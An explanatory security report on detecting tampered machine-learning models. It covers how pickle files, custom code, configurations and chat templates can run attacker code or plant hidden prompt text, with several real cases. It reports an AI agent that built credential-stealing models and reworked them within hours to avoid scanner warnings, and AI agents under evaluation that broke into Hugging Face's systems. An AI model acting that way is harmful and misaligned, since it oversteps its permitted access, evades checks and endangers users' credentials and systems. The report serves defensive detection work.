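# Detecting Tampered Machine-Learning Models and Components: Loading Events, Version Records and Integrity Checks

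## What does a machine-learning system load, and what counts as tampering?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers, called weights, that a developer obtained by training on data. Most organisations that use such models download a trained one instead of training their own. They get it from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish, and run it with software libraries that other people maintain. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest of these hubs. A repository is a folder of files and the history of their changes.

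Any file that a machine-learning system loads is an artifact, and an attacker who controls one artifact may control much of what the system does. Tampering means changing an artifact without the consent of the people who made it or rely on it. To detect tampering, an organisation needs to know which files it loads, what each one can do, and what traces a harmful one would leave.

### An example: the help-desk service

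In this example, a company runs a help-desk assistant for its customers but trains no models itself. Its engineers choose a language model with about 7.6 billion weights from Hugging Face. The example's files are based on a real upload of an older model in the Qwen2 family. The Hugging Face page for that commit (one saved set of changes) lists eleven new files.

The service starts with a line of Python that calls the function `from_pretrained`. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the company's Transformers library, describes how this function loads a model. The function downloads the configuration and the weights. The configuration file, `config.json`, holds two dozen settings, including the architecture's name, the number of layers (28) and the vocabulary size (152,064 entries). The library uses the architecture's name to pick a matching Python class in its own code, then builds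 the model with random numbers as weights. It then reads the trained weights from disk and replaces the random numbers with them. In this upload, the weights fill four files of between 3.5 and 4 gigabytes each, and a small index file maps each group of weights to the file that holds it.

The service now has a model, but the model works on numbers, so a tokenizer has to convert the customer's text. It cuts the text into pieces called tokens and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary.

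A language model can only continue a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* points out, so a conversation has to be converted into one before the model can answer. When a customer asks how to reset a password, the chat template takes the list of messages, puts a marker before each to show whether it comes from the company, the customer or the assistant, and adds a last marker that opens the assistant's turn. The tokenizer converts the result into tokens, the model generates the tokens that come next, and the tokenizer turns those back into text.

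Some models also need their own Python code. If a research group invents a new kind of layer, the standard library has no class for it, so the group must ship the code with the weights. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of the Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Transformers runs it only when the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`, and the code then has the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. The help-desk service uses a standard architecture and leaves the option off. This default is sensible but has had gaps. SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* shows a June 2026 change to Transformers. Before that change, a developer who pointed the text-generation function at a local copy of a repository would run that repository's generation script without having opted in.

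### Which files can carry instructions

| Component | In the help-desk service | What it does | Can it carry instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | `config.json`, `generation_config.json` | Sets the architecture, sizes and limits on output | No code of its own, but entries can point to other files or repositories |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, `vocab.json`, `merges.txt` | Converts text to numbers and back | Normally only tables and rules |
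| Chat template | An entry in `tokenizer_config.json` | Formats every conversation | Yes: a small program, and text that enters the prompt |
| Weights | Four safetensors files and an index | Determine the model's answers | No code in safetensors; code is possible in pickle |
| Custom model code | None | Defines architectures that the library lacks | Yes: ordinary Python |
| Libraries | PyTorch, Transformers and the packages they need | Build and run the model | Yes: they consist of code |

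Whether loading weights can run code depends on the file format. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header. The raw numbers come next. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. The older format, pickle, stores objects as small programs that run when someone loads the file. `from_pretrained` uses safetensors files if the repository has them, so the same line of Python may read only data from one repository but run a stored program from another.

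*A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes how attackers can misuse configuration files, even though these files hold only names and values. Many contain an entry, `_name_or_path`, that an attacker can edit to redirect users to a malicious model in another repository. Some older files have entries that can lead to third-party downloads or code execution. The paper's tool, ConfigScan, checks among other things whether `_name_or_path` matches the name of the repository the file came from.

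The chat template is the component that engineers can most easily mistake for a setting. It is a program in Jinja, a templating language with loops and conditions, and it runs for every message after the model has loaded. According to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, it can be supplied as a separate Jinja file, a JSON file or an entry inside `tokenizer_config.json`. GGUF, a format used mainly to run models on people's own machines, stores the template and the weights in a single file, so an engineer who downloads what looks like only weights also receives a program. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files across roughly 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates among them.

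### Where an attacker can enter

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its entry *AI Supply Chain Compromise* describes how an adversary gains initial access to a system "by compromising the unique portions of the AI supply chain". These portions include hardware, data and its annotations, the AI software stack and the model. The attacker sometimes needs further access to complete the attack.

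ATLAS divides the technique into sub-techniques. MITRE's *Model* describes the common practice of downloading an open model and training it further on a smaller private dataset. According to the entry, loading a model often means executing some saved code, and an attacker can compromise the saved file with traditional malware or AI-specific techniques. MITRE's *AI Software* covers frameworks, their dependencies, the engines that serve models, configuration files and example notebooks.

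NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which security agencies from eight countries issued jointly, gives much the same breakdown: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Of these, the help-desk service loads the model and the software as files. It never handles the training data, but that data still affects it through the model's weights.

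### What the attacker wants

MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* entry covers adversaries who may aim to change a model's behaviour or introduce malicious code. The two leave such different traces that it helps to treat them separately.

An attacker who wants to run code on the host is targeting the computer and uses the model only to deliver the code. The help-desk server may hold customer records and passwords for other systems, and a program running there can copy them or open a connection for remote control. MITRE's *Embed Malware* warns that a model carrying such code may still operate as expected, so a week of good answers to customers is no evidence that the file was clean.

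An attacker can change a model's behaviour without compromising the computer it runs on. For example, an assistant could work normally except that it sends customers who ask about refunds to a fraudulent site. The attacker could alter the weights, by editing them directly or by further training, and MITRE's *Poison AI Model* notes that the change may affect only targeted topics or facts. The attacker could instead alter the chat template, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fogel and colleagues contrast this with an earlier flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running models locally. It rendered templates without a sandbox (a restricted environment for untrusted code), so a malicious template could run commands on the host. A sandbox prevents that, but it doesn't stop a template from using ordinary Jinja to add a hidden sentence to the prompt, because templates are designed to add text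 to prompts.

An attacker can also use code execution to change a model's behaviour. Code that runs during loading has the privileges of the service, which normally include writing to the folder where the service keeps its downloaded files. The code could replace the weights or the template there and then delete itself, so the next restart would look normal. Changed behaviour can also lead to code execution. Fogel and colleagues used altered templates to make AI agents, models that can operate software tools, leak credentials and insert harmful code into software projects. A bad template in the help-desk assistant would mislead customers even if the assistant could only write text, and would also endanger the server if the assistant could run commands.

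### Altered, or harmful from the start

If the help-desk service has loaded a harmful file, either someone changed the file after its publisher released it, or the publisher released a file that was already harmful. There is a good original to compare the file with only in the first case.

Siddiq and colleagues describe three attack routes, each of which leaves the good original in a different place. An attacker may copy a harmless model, add a payload and publish the result under another name as an improved version. The original is then in a different repository, and the user has to know that it exists. An attacker may instead hijack a trusted maintainer's account, in which case the good copy is the previous commit in the same repository. Or the attacker may change the files on their way to the user or in the user's local cache, while the hub still holds the right ones. A simple comparison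 with the hub detects only the third attack, because in the first two the hub itself distributes the harmful version.

A harmful publisher is a harder problem, because there may be no clean original. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* covers entirely new models as well as poisoned variants of existing ones. Conventional software has the same problem. SLSA, a set of standards for protecting software between its source code and its users, lists a malicious producer as a separate threat but does not directly address it. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives the example of SpySheriff, which was sold as protection against spyware but was itself malicious. Every integrity check on SpySheriff could have passed, since customers received exactly what the producer meant to send.

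MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes a case between the two, in which a publisher releases a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it, and then pushes a malicious update. The harm comes from the publisher, but a harmless earlier version exists, so a record of versions will show the change. According to MITRE, this works because organisations tend to examine a component most closely when they first consider it.

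A difference from the original does not prove tampering either. Fogel and colleagues observe that the companies that train open models usually release them at full precision, and that volunteers then produce most of the compressed copies people run. Compression rewrites the weights, so a compressed copy won't match the original file whether or not anyone has tampered with it. A checker can still extract the template and compare it separately, since compressing the weights gives no reason to change it.

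### What evidence there is, and what it can settle

The evidence comes from three places: the file at rest, the act of loading it, and the history of its versions.

The simplest evidence for a file at rest is a digest, a short value that a hash function computes from the file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. The commit page for the help-desk model lists the digest and size of each weight file; the first file's digest begins with b6d4b6e8. If the engineers compute the same digest from their own copy, they have the bytes that the hub lists. A signature adds cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or account endorsed those bytes. Neither a digest nor a signature shows that the bytes are harmless. NCSC New Zealand cautions that such checks verify data only against its source and miss any change someone made before publishing.

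A scanner doesn't need an original copy for comparison. It inspects the file, without loading it, for signs of harm such as a call that starts another program. Its results cover only the parts it reads. Siddiq and colleagues ran four tools (ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit) on repositories with custom code and got no findings in the Python code that runs when a model is loaded, which they attribute to the tools' focus on stored model files. The lack of findings does not prove that the code was safe.

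Scanners also raise false alarms, or false positives, over harmless files. A tool that wrongly flagged one harmless repository in a hundred would produce about 21,000 false alarms on Hugging Face. Siddiq and colleagues also used Bandit, a general checker for Python code, and 78% of its findings on Hugging Face concerned the `assert` statement, a common and low-risk way to test a condition. These warnings were about coding habits, and a security team looking for tampering would have to set nearly all of them aside.

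Another kind of evidence is the loading event, a recorded action during loading such as opening a file, importing a module, starting a process or making a network connection. The help-desk service should open its configuration, tokenizer and weight files, import PyTorch and Transformers, and contact the hub if it has no local copy. It should not need to start a command shell. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) argues that a model's expected interactions with its host are so narrow and predictable that a deviation is a strong sign of malice.

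Such records are suited to detecting attacks on the computer. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) present ModelShield, a tool that monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, both when a model is loaded and when it is later used. On an independent dataset, they report that it produced no false positives and missed only those harmful models whose payloads produced no malicious behaviour at runtime. A chat template that adds a hidden sentence to the prompt could well belong to that group, because the service reads a file it always reads and the operating system receives no unusual request.

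The version history can show what changed, when, and under which account. It also lets engineers pin the model to one exact commit, so that a later update reaches the service only when someone decides to accept it. Hugging Face recommends this as an extra precaution for models with custom code. A new line in a chat template appears in the history as readable text. For a weight file, the history stores a three-line pointer with a digest and a size, so when the publisher replaces the file, an engineer can tell from the entry that the weights changed but not what the new ones do.

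## How have malicious models reached their users?

Anyone can open an account on a model hub and publish a malicious file, but getting someone to run it is harder. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, 5stars217 (2024), who had attacked companies with their permission, was less worried about harmful files that nobody will run than about the hub features that lead people to run them. 5stars217 considered Hugging Face's handling of organisations the worst of these features, because an attacker could register a company's name and mislead its engineers. Attackers have since found other ways to reach users, including files that run when a user loads them and automated publishing. In July 2026 an intruder also got inside the hub itself.

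### The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that detects and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI published it at `openai/privacy-filter`, but by 7 May a copy at `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` had reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories.

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found malicious code in the copy that day and published a first warning while the repository was still trending. The fuller version, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), explains how the attack worked. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The instructions differed in one place, where they told users to download the whole repository and run a script, `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py`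 on Linux and macOS.

The loader script first printed fake training output for a dummy model. It then called a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum. The function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it hidden from the user. On Windows, the command started a series of downloads that ended with an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots and sends them to the attacker. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently. Because the command was stored on the text-sharing site, the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the repository, so the digest of `loader.py` and the version history would have stayed the same.

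There is strong evidence of what the file did, because HiddenLayer read the code, ran the infostealer in an isolated environment and watched it send data out. There is little reliable evidence of how many people it harmed. The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considered both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run a file from the repository on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised, but did not estimate how many people had done so.

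Some of the same accounts also followed a user called `anthfu`, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April with names based on well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The loader scripts in these repositories fetched commands from the same address. The campaign was therefore at least 13 days old when HiddenLayer reported it. Hugging Face removed the Privacy Filter copy after the report.

### How many look-alikes are there?

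Attackers used this trick on software registries before they used it on model hubs. Protect AI, another security company, describes accounts on Hugging Face whose names resemble or exactly match those of known organisations, a practice called typosquatting or namesquatting. Hugging Face lets an organisation verify itself by proving that it controls a web domain, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%) had done so. Users could therefore infer very little from a missing verification mark at the time. The paper also notes that every new state-of-the-art model creates a new opportunity for imitators. The Privacy Filter copy, for example, appeared within weeks of the original.

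In June 2025, researchers at two Chinese universities presented a widely repeated count of 1,574 "potentially malicious" typosquatting models on Hugging Face. They compared the models on the hub with the 100 most downloaded models, and the datasets with the 100 top trending datasets. They also checked organisation names for typosquatting.

| What they examined | Number examined | Typosquatting cases | Share with signs of bad intent |
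|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2%, estimated from a sample |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% |

The 1,574 models are therefore suspected cases of name-squatting. The researchers found suspicious and harmful characteristics in 10.4% of them, or about 164 models. That is about one in every 6,200 of all the models they examined.

Names on a hub often resemble each other for innocent reasons, since people who compress or retrain a popular model usually keep its name in the new one. Software registries have a similar problem. *TypoSmart* (2025), which describes a system for finding typosquatted packages, reports that checking a package's metadata as well as its name cut false positives by 70.4%. The count of 1,574 may also be too low, because a comparison with the 100 most downloaded models can miss a copy of a recently released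 model. It would also miss an attacker who takes over an exact name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that someone can re-register a deleted account's name and supply models to any system that still fetches them by that name.

### PyTorch files that attack when loaded

The Privacy Filter attack worked only if the user ran a script by hand, whereas the code in a malicious pickle file runs when the file is loaded.

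Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, a report the security company last updated in July 2026, examines four malicious model files from one suspicious Hugging Face account. The `.pth` in the title is a common file ending for PyTorch models. Loading one of these files with PyTorch's `torch.load` function ran commands that downloaded and started a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer from elsewhere. Rapid7 found the commands by reading the files. It then ran the trojan and watched it try to contact a server through Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that conceals the server's real address. The trojan's settings identified it as a product of VShell, a tool its developer made for authorised security tests but that criminals and suspected state-backed groups have also used. Rapid7 did not say who was behind the account.

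It also did not report any downloads or victims. Few people would probably have taken the files for real models. Rapid7 lists two of them at 495 bytes each and a third at 1,583 bytes, whereas each weight file in the help-desk service is at least 3.5 gigabytes. Their names, such as `ws.pth` and `kcp.pth`, don't imitate any well-known model either. The attacker may have been testing the method or may have planned to send chosen victims to the files, and the published evidence fits both.

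Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7 looked at the repository. An engineer who visited the page could have seen it, but a program that downloads files by name does not need to open the page. Such warnings also depend on what Hugging Face's scanners can detect, and the scanners missed the two nullifAI models that the security company ReversingLabs found in 2025.

### The agent that leaked its own keys

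In November 2026 the software security company JFrog investigated a campaign in which an AI agent appears to have published the malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. On 24 November a new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which looked like a small language model but contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. Its configuration file directed the Transformers library to the attacker's Python code, which ran when anyone loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` switched on. The attacker also hid the same code in two pickle files.

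The program collected the passwords and keys that servers commonly keep in their settings, then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A server that downloads models contacts Hugging Face anyway, so the destination would not have looked unusual.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had created it. It collected that machine's secrets, including an API key (a password for a paid online service), a database password and an AI agent's task list, and posted them online. JFrog concluded from this material, with high confidence, that the model was made by that agent, ARTEX, which was built for offensive security and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

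The same account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loads. Five hours after the first model, it published a second, `mistral-7b-utterance`, under a new account name. The second model contained no weights, so a scanner that inspects pickle files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Only two were presented as usable models. The rest were the nine tests and two repositories called `loot` and `lootrepo`.

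JFrog found no victims, and the evidence for this is better than in the other cases. The program was designed to send whatever it stole to two places that JFrog could inspect, and both were empty. Checking them would miss a computer on which the program ran but could not upload anything.

This campaign was discovered because the agent made a mistake that a more careful operator could avoid. The agent took only five hours to go from a model with malicious pickle files to one that triggered no warning. If agents can do this reliably, removing repositories one at a time will protect users less than it did when a person had to build each attack.

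### The break-in at Hugging Face

An intruder who could change files in the hub's storage could alter a popular model without impersonating anyone. Everyone who downloaded it would then get the altered version from the correct address, and that version would match any digest the intruder had also changed.

In July 2026 an intruder reached part of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model powered it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved. OpenAI (2026) described it as a security incident during a model evaluation, and brought in outside advisers, including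 the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through activity on its own servers. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise in security records, and several warnings together pointed to a compromise. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what had happened. As far as the disclosure describes, no check of a model file contributed to the discovery.

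Hugging Face wrote that it had "found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (small applications hosted on the hub). It said its container images (ready-made software environments) and published packages had been "verified clean", which is a stronger claim because it implies that someone examined them and they passed. Finding no evidence is reassuring only to the extent that someone looked, and the disclosure does not explain how the company checked the models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the statement as the company's own, without independent confirmation.

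Still, nobody has reported receiving an altered model because of this intrusion. An organisation that had recorded its models' digests before July could test the claim for those models by downloading them again and comparing the digests. The company was right to check its packages too, since a compromised library can reach a user who never downloads a bad model. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes how this happened with two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package.

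### What a download count measures

Reports on malicious models tend to quote download counts because victim numbers are missing. A download count records requests for a file, so it can be far above or far below the number of computers that hold the file. A company's test system that fetches a model every night can add 30 downloads a month for one team. If another company downloads a model once and copies it to 500 machines, the hub records one download.

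A malicious model does not harm everyone who downloads it. The Privacy Filter copy harmed only people who ran a script on Windows, and JFrog's two models mainly threatened people who had switched on `trust_remote_code`. Some attacks require more action from the user. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, covers five malicious repositories with 2,428 downloads between them. In the best-studied campaign, the attack worked only if the user ran a harmful command suggested in the GGUF model's output.

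A high count doesn't show that a model is safe either, because attackers can fake popularity. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that JFrog uncovered in late November 2026. The attackers created at least 3,501 Spaces and 201 model repositories on Hugging Face, and linked the Spaces to pages on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Their GitHub accounts gave each other about 340,000 stars, the site's equivalent of likes, or roughly 200 per repository. Most of the 175 Hugging Face accounts behind the Spaces were created the previous year, so a rule against trusting brand-new accounts would not have caught them.

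Fake popularity can also attract real users. The Privacy Filter copy's likes and downloads were probably mostly fake, but they coincided with the copy ranking first on the trending list, where people look for models to try. The inflated download count is a poor estimate of how many people had downloaded the copy, but it may well have led more people to download it.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

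The cases that become public have usually been conspicuous in some way. The Privacy Filter copy topped a public ranking, the ARTEX agent published its own passwords, and Rapid7's files contained readable commands and already carried a warning. A malicious model that only five companies downloaded, and that contacted its owner only once, might never be reported.

Search methods also affect which attacks are found. Security companies look mainly for code that a file should not contain, so nearly all the known cases are attacks on the computer. The GGUF models come closest to an attack that only changes a model's behaviour, because the attackers altered the chat template to make the model suggest the command. But they also attached a Windows program to the model file, which a scanner could detect. This kind of search would probably have missed a model whose weights had only been adjusted to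 recommend a fraudulent site. The lack of such cases is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that the security company Aikido found 42 pages for stealing login details among Hugging Face's Spaces in October 2026. Of these, 23 had been online for over a year. Although these were web pages rather than models, they show how long harmful content can stay on the hub before anyone reports it. However, a search on a single day is more likely to find pages that last a year than pages that last two days, and JFrog believes the game-cheat attackers expected theirs to last only a couple of days.

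Other errors make the problem look larger than it is. Some files that scanners flag are experiments by security researchers. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about 20% of an earlier set of models that JFrog flagged could open a remote connection to the user's computer. Many of them appeared to come from KREONET, a South Korean research network, which suggests that researchers may have made them. Some reports of malware on the hub involve no malicious model. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, describes an attacker who used Hugging Face only to store malware and stolen data for a harmful JavaScript package.

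Most of the companies that publish these findings sell security products, which gives them a reason to search for malicious models but also to publicise the most dramatic results. Their technical evidence is often good, and other researchers can check it when a report includes file digests, as Rapid7's and HiddenLayer's do. However, it does not establish an infection rate. The GGUF search found five malicious repositories among 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, while the typosquatting study found suspicious signs in about one model in 6,200. This hundredfold difference comes largely from what each search counted, and the help-desk company cannot use either figure to estimate how likely its next download is to be malicious.

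## How can opening a model run an attacker's code?

To load a model, a framework rebuilds Python objects from files, often by running code. An attacker can influence that code in three ways. The weight file may be a pickle, which contains instructions for Python to carry out. The repository may supply its own Python files, which the library runs if the user permits it. The configuration may name functions for the framework to call, and the framework may accept a harmful one.

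### How a pickle file runs

A trained model is an object of a class that some developer wrote, and pickle's designers could not foresee how to rebuild objects of every such class. They therefore let a file specify a function and its arguments, and loading the file calls that function to recreate the object. Pickle does not require the function to be related to models, so an attacker can specify one that runs a command.

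Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle file as a program for a simple virtual machine inside Python. The machine runs each of the file's instructions once, in order. It keeps the objects it is working on in a stack, where each new item goes on top. Most instructions only put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or collect several items into a list.

Two pickle instructions, `GLOBAL` and `REDUCE`, are dangerous. `GLOBAL` names a module (a file of Python code) and a function or class inside it. Python imports the module and puts that function or class on the stack. `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result in their place. The pickle below uses both instructions to print "hello".

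| Instruction | What happens | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` (`builtins`, `print`) | Python looks up its own `print` function | `print` |
| `MARK` | A marker shows where the arguments begin | `print`, marker |
| `STRING` (`'hello'`) | The text goes on the stack | `print`, marker, `'hello'` |
| `TUPLE` | Everything above the marker becomes a list of arguments | `print`, `('hello',)` |
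| `REDUCE` | Python calls `print('hello')`, and the word appears on the screen | `None` |
| `STOP` | The top item goes back to the program that opened the file | Empty |

Python's *pickle*, the official documentation of the format, has a nearly identical example that passes a harmless command to the operating system.

The function runs at `REDUCE`, but the program that opened the file doesn't receive an object until `STOP`. In this example it receives `None`, Python's value for "nothing", because `print` returns no result. A check that the object is a model with the right number of layers would reject `None`, but only after the word had appeared on the screen. An error during loading is also too late to prevent the call if it occurs afterward. A more careful attacker could write a file that discards the function's result and then builds a working model, which would pass the check.

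The file contains the name `print` but none of the function's code. According to Python's documentation, pickle stores every function by name, and the code has to be on the computer that loads the file. A malicious pickle can therefore be very small. The example takes up 29 bytes in pickle's oldest, text-based form, and two of the files that Rapid7 examined took up only 495 bytes.

A pickle can call ordinary Python functions, which can do anything Python can, even though pickle's own instructions include no loops, conditions or arithmetic. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) notes that a reader might reasonably conclude from these limits that the format is safe. `GLOBAL` is dangerous even without `REDUCE`, because it imports a module, and importing a module runs the code in it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* also mentions `STACK_GLOBAL`, a later version of `GLOBAL` that takes the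 two names from the stack.

Python's developers have long known that opening a pickle can run code. Early versions restricted which functions `REDUCE` could call, but the developers removed the restriction in Python 2.3. They explained in source code comments that nobody had done enough analysis to guarantee that untrusted pickles were safe, and that no use of the format justified the effort. The documentation now includes a warning to open only trusted pickles.

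The `pickletools` module, which comes with Python, lists the instructions in a suspicious file without running them. The similar command `python -m pickle` also displays a file's contents, but it does so by loading the file, which runs any code inside.

### Python files in the repository

Some models need Python code that the standard library lacks, and the user has to allow it with `trust_remote_code`. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), a report for the security company Zafran, explains how this works in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library's `from_pretrained` function reads a configuration file that names a pipeline, the class that coordinates the model's parts. If the pipeline is custom, the function stops with an error message that gives the name of the Python file, a link to a page where the user can read it, and instructions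 for turning on `trust_remote_code`.

If the user does so, Python imports the file, which runs it from top to bottom. As with pickle, the code runs before the user has a model, but here the user has had a chance to read it first. This helps little if the user can't judge the code or is in a hurry. The option also permits everything in the file, even when the user needs only one unusual layer.

Someone who reviews a model's code before loading it can still end up running different code. Zaban and Shani found that some loading functions in Transformers recorded which commit the configuration came from but did not pass it to the function that fetched the Python file, so that function fetched the newest version. A publisher could therefore show reviewers a harmless file, replace it briefly, and then restore it. Transformers printed a warning that it had downloaded a new version of the file and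 advised pinning a revision, but ran the code anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

### How Diffusers checked one thing and loaded another

A user who leaves `trust_remote_code` off still depends on the library to detect custom code, and Diffusers sometimes failed to do so before version 0.38.0. Zaban and Shani reported two flaws, and a GitHub user called Vancir reported three related ones.

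The cause was the order of steps in `from_pretrained`. It first called a download function, which read the configuration and the list of files, checked for custom code, and stopped if it found any that the user had not allowed. After the download, `from_pretrained` read the configuration again from the local copy, worked out which Python file to use, and imported it without another check. An attacker's code would therefore run if the download check missed it but the loading step found it.

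The flaw listed as CVE-2026-45804 in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, depended on timing. The download function made two separate requests to the hub, one for the configuration and one for everything else, and by default each request fetched the latest version. If the publisher changed the configuration between the requests, the check examined the harmless version but the loader used the other one. The gap was about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, far too short to target a particular user. But with a popular model, an attacker could make the change repeatedly and wait for someone's download to coincide with it.

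If a model had 100,000 first-time downloads a day, or slightly more than one a second, about three in ten changes to its configuration would succeed against at least one user. Users who began a download while the altered configuration was in place should have received the usual refusal, so some of them might have noticed the attack. It could not affect users who already had all the files, and pinning a revision would have made both requests fetch the same version.

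In CVE-2026-44827, if the user did not name a custom pipeline, the loading step turned Python's value `None` into text and looked for a file called `None.py`. The check did not do this conversion, so it ignored the file. A repository with a harmful `None.py` therefore passed the check, and its code ran even with the option off. The publisher did not have to change anything between the check and the load. The file could also supply a working pipeline, so the user would have received a model that behaved normally.

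Vancir's three cases share one identifier, CVE-2026-44513. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository and a pipeline from another, and the check searched the file list of the wrong repository. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder, so Diffusers did not need to download the model and never called the function that contained the check. In one of these cases it then ran custom code from the folder, and in the other it fetched and ran a pipeline from an attacker's repository on the hub. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) attributes all three to the position of the check, which should have been where the library loads code.

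Version 0.38.0 moved it there. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, about six weeks after their report to Hugging Face, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates it to 1 May. Neither source describes a real attack that used the flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the library's maintainers recommended searching local model folders for unexpected Python files if users could not update at once. This search would reveal a `None.py`, but it would not help a user who loaded a model straight from the hub.

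### Configuration that a framework turns into objects

Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, saves a model as a `.keras` file, a ZIP archive that holds the weights and a `config.json` that describes the layers. To rebuild each layer, Keras imports the module that the description names, finds the class, and calls it with the listed settings. A pickle does much the same with `GLOBAL` and `REDUCE`. So although JSON is a plain text format that a program can read without running anything in it, the format alone does not make the file safe.

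The Keras developers had already dealt with one danger, the Lambda layer, which contains a function that the model's author wrote. Keras saves the function's compiled code inside the configuration. Version 2.13 added a `safe_mode` option, on by default, that blocks such code from loading.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found a way to run commands without storing any code in the model file. When Keras looked up a layer's name and found an ordinary function, it accepted the function without further checks. The researchers' test file named a Python standard library function that starts other programs, and Keras called it while assembling the model. Safe mode was on but didn't stop this, because it checked only for stored code in Lambda layers. Keras 3.9 fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-1550) by limiting imports to an approved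 list of modules, most of them Keras's own.

The researchers then got past the approved list using only functions it allowed, because it excluded outside code but still permitted some Keras functions that an attacker could misuse. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function instead of storing one, and Keras contains an internal function that can switch safe mode off. Their file called that function first and then used Keras's loader to open a model without that protection. Keras's developers responded by restricting loading to objects of a type meant for saving and blocking several internal functions.

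Datasets can also cause code to run. Zaban and Shani cite Hugging Face's explanation that the July 2026 intruder got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two ways of running code in the company's data-processing system.

### Six flaws in formats meant to be safe

Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws, three in Keras and three in Skops. Skops is a format for models made with scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning. Each flaw allowed a file to run any code the attacker chose. The researchers reported the flaws privately, and the maintainers of both projects fixed all six. JFrog had independently found part of one of the flaws.

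Before Skops loads a model, it lists any types in the file that it does not already trust, and the user has to approve them. In two of the flaws, the name Skops showed the user differed from the one it then used. With one test file, Skops asked the user to approve `int`, Python's type for whole numbers, while the loader reached functions that can run arbitrary code, so even a user who read the list carefully would have had no reason to object. Skops 0.12.0 checks and displays the names it actually uses.

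The other two flaws came from support for older formats. Skops has to load a model file to generate a documentation page for it. If the file was not a Skops archive, Skops silently used joblib, a loader based on pickle. Keras still opened models in its older HDF5 format, but it ignored `safe_mode` for these files without warning, so setting `safe_mode=True` gave no protection.

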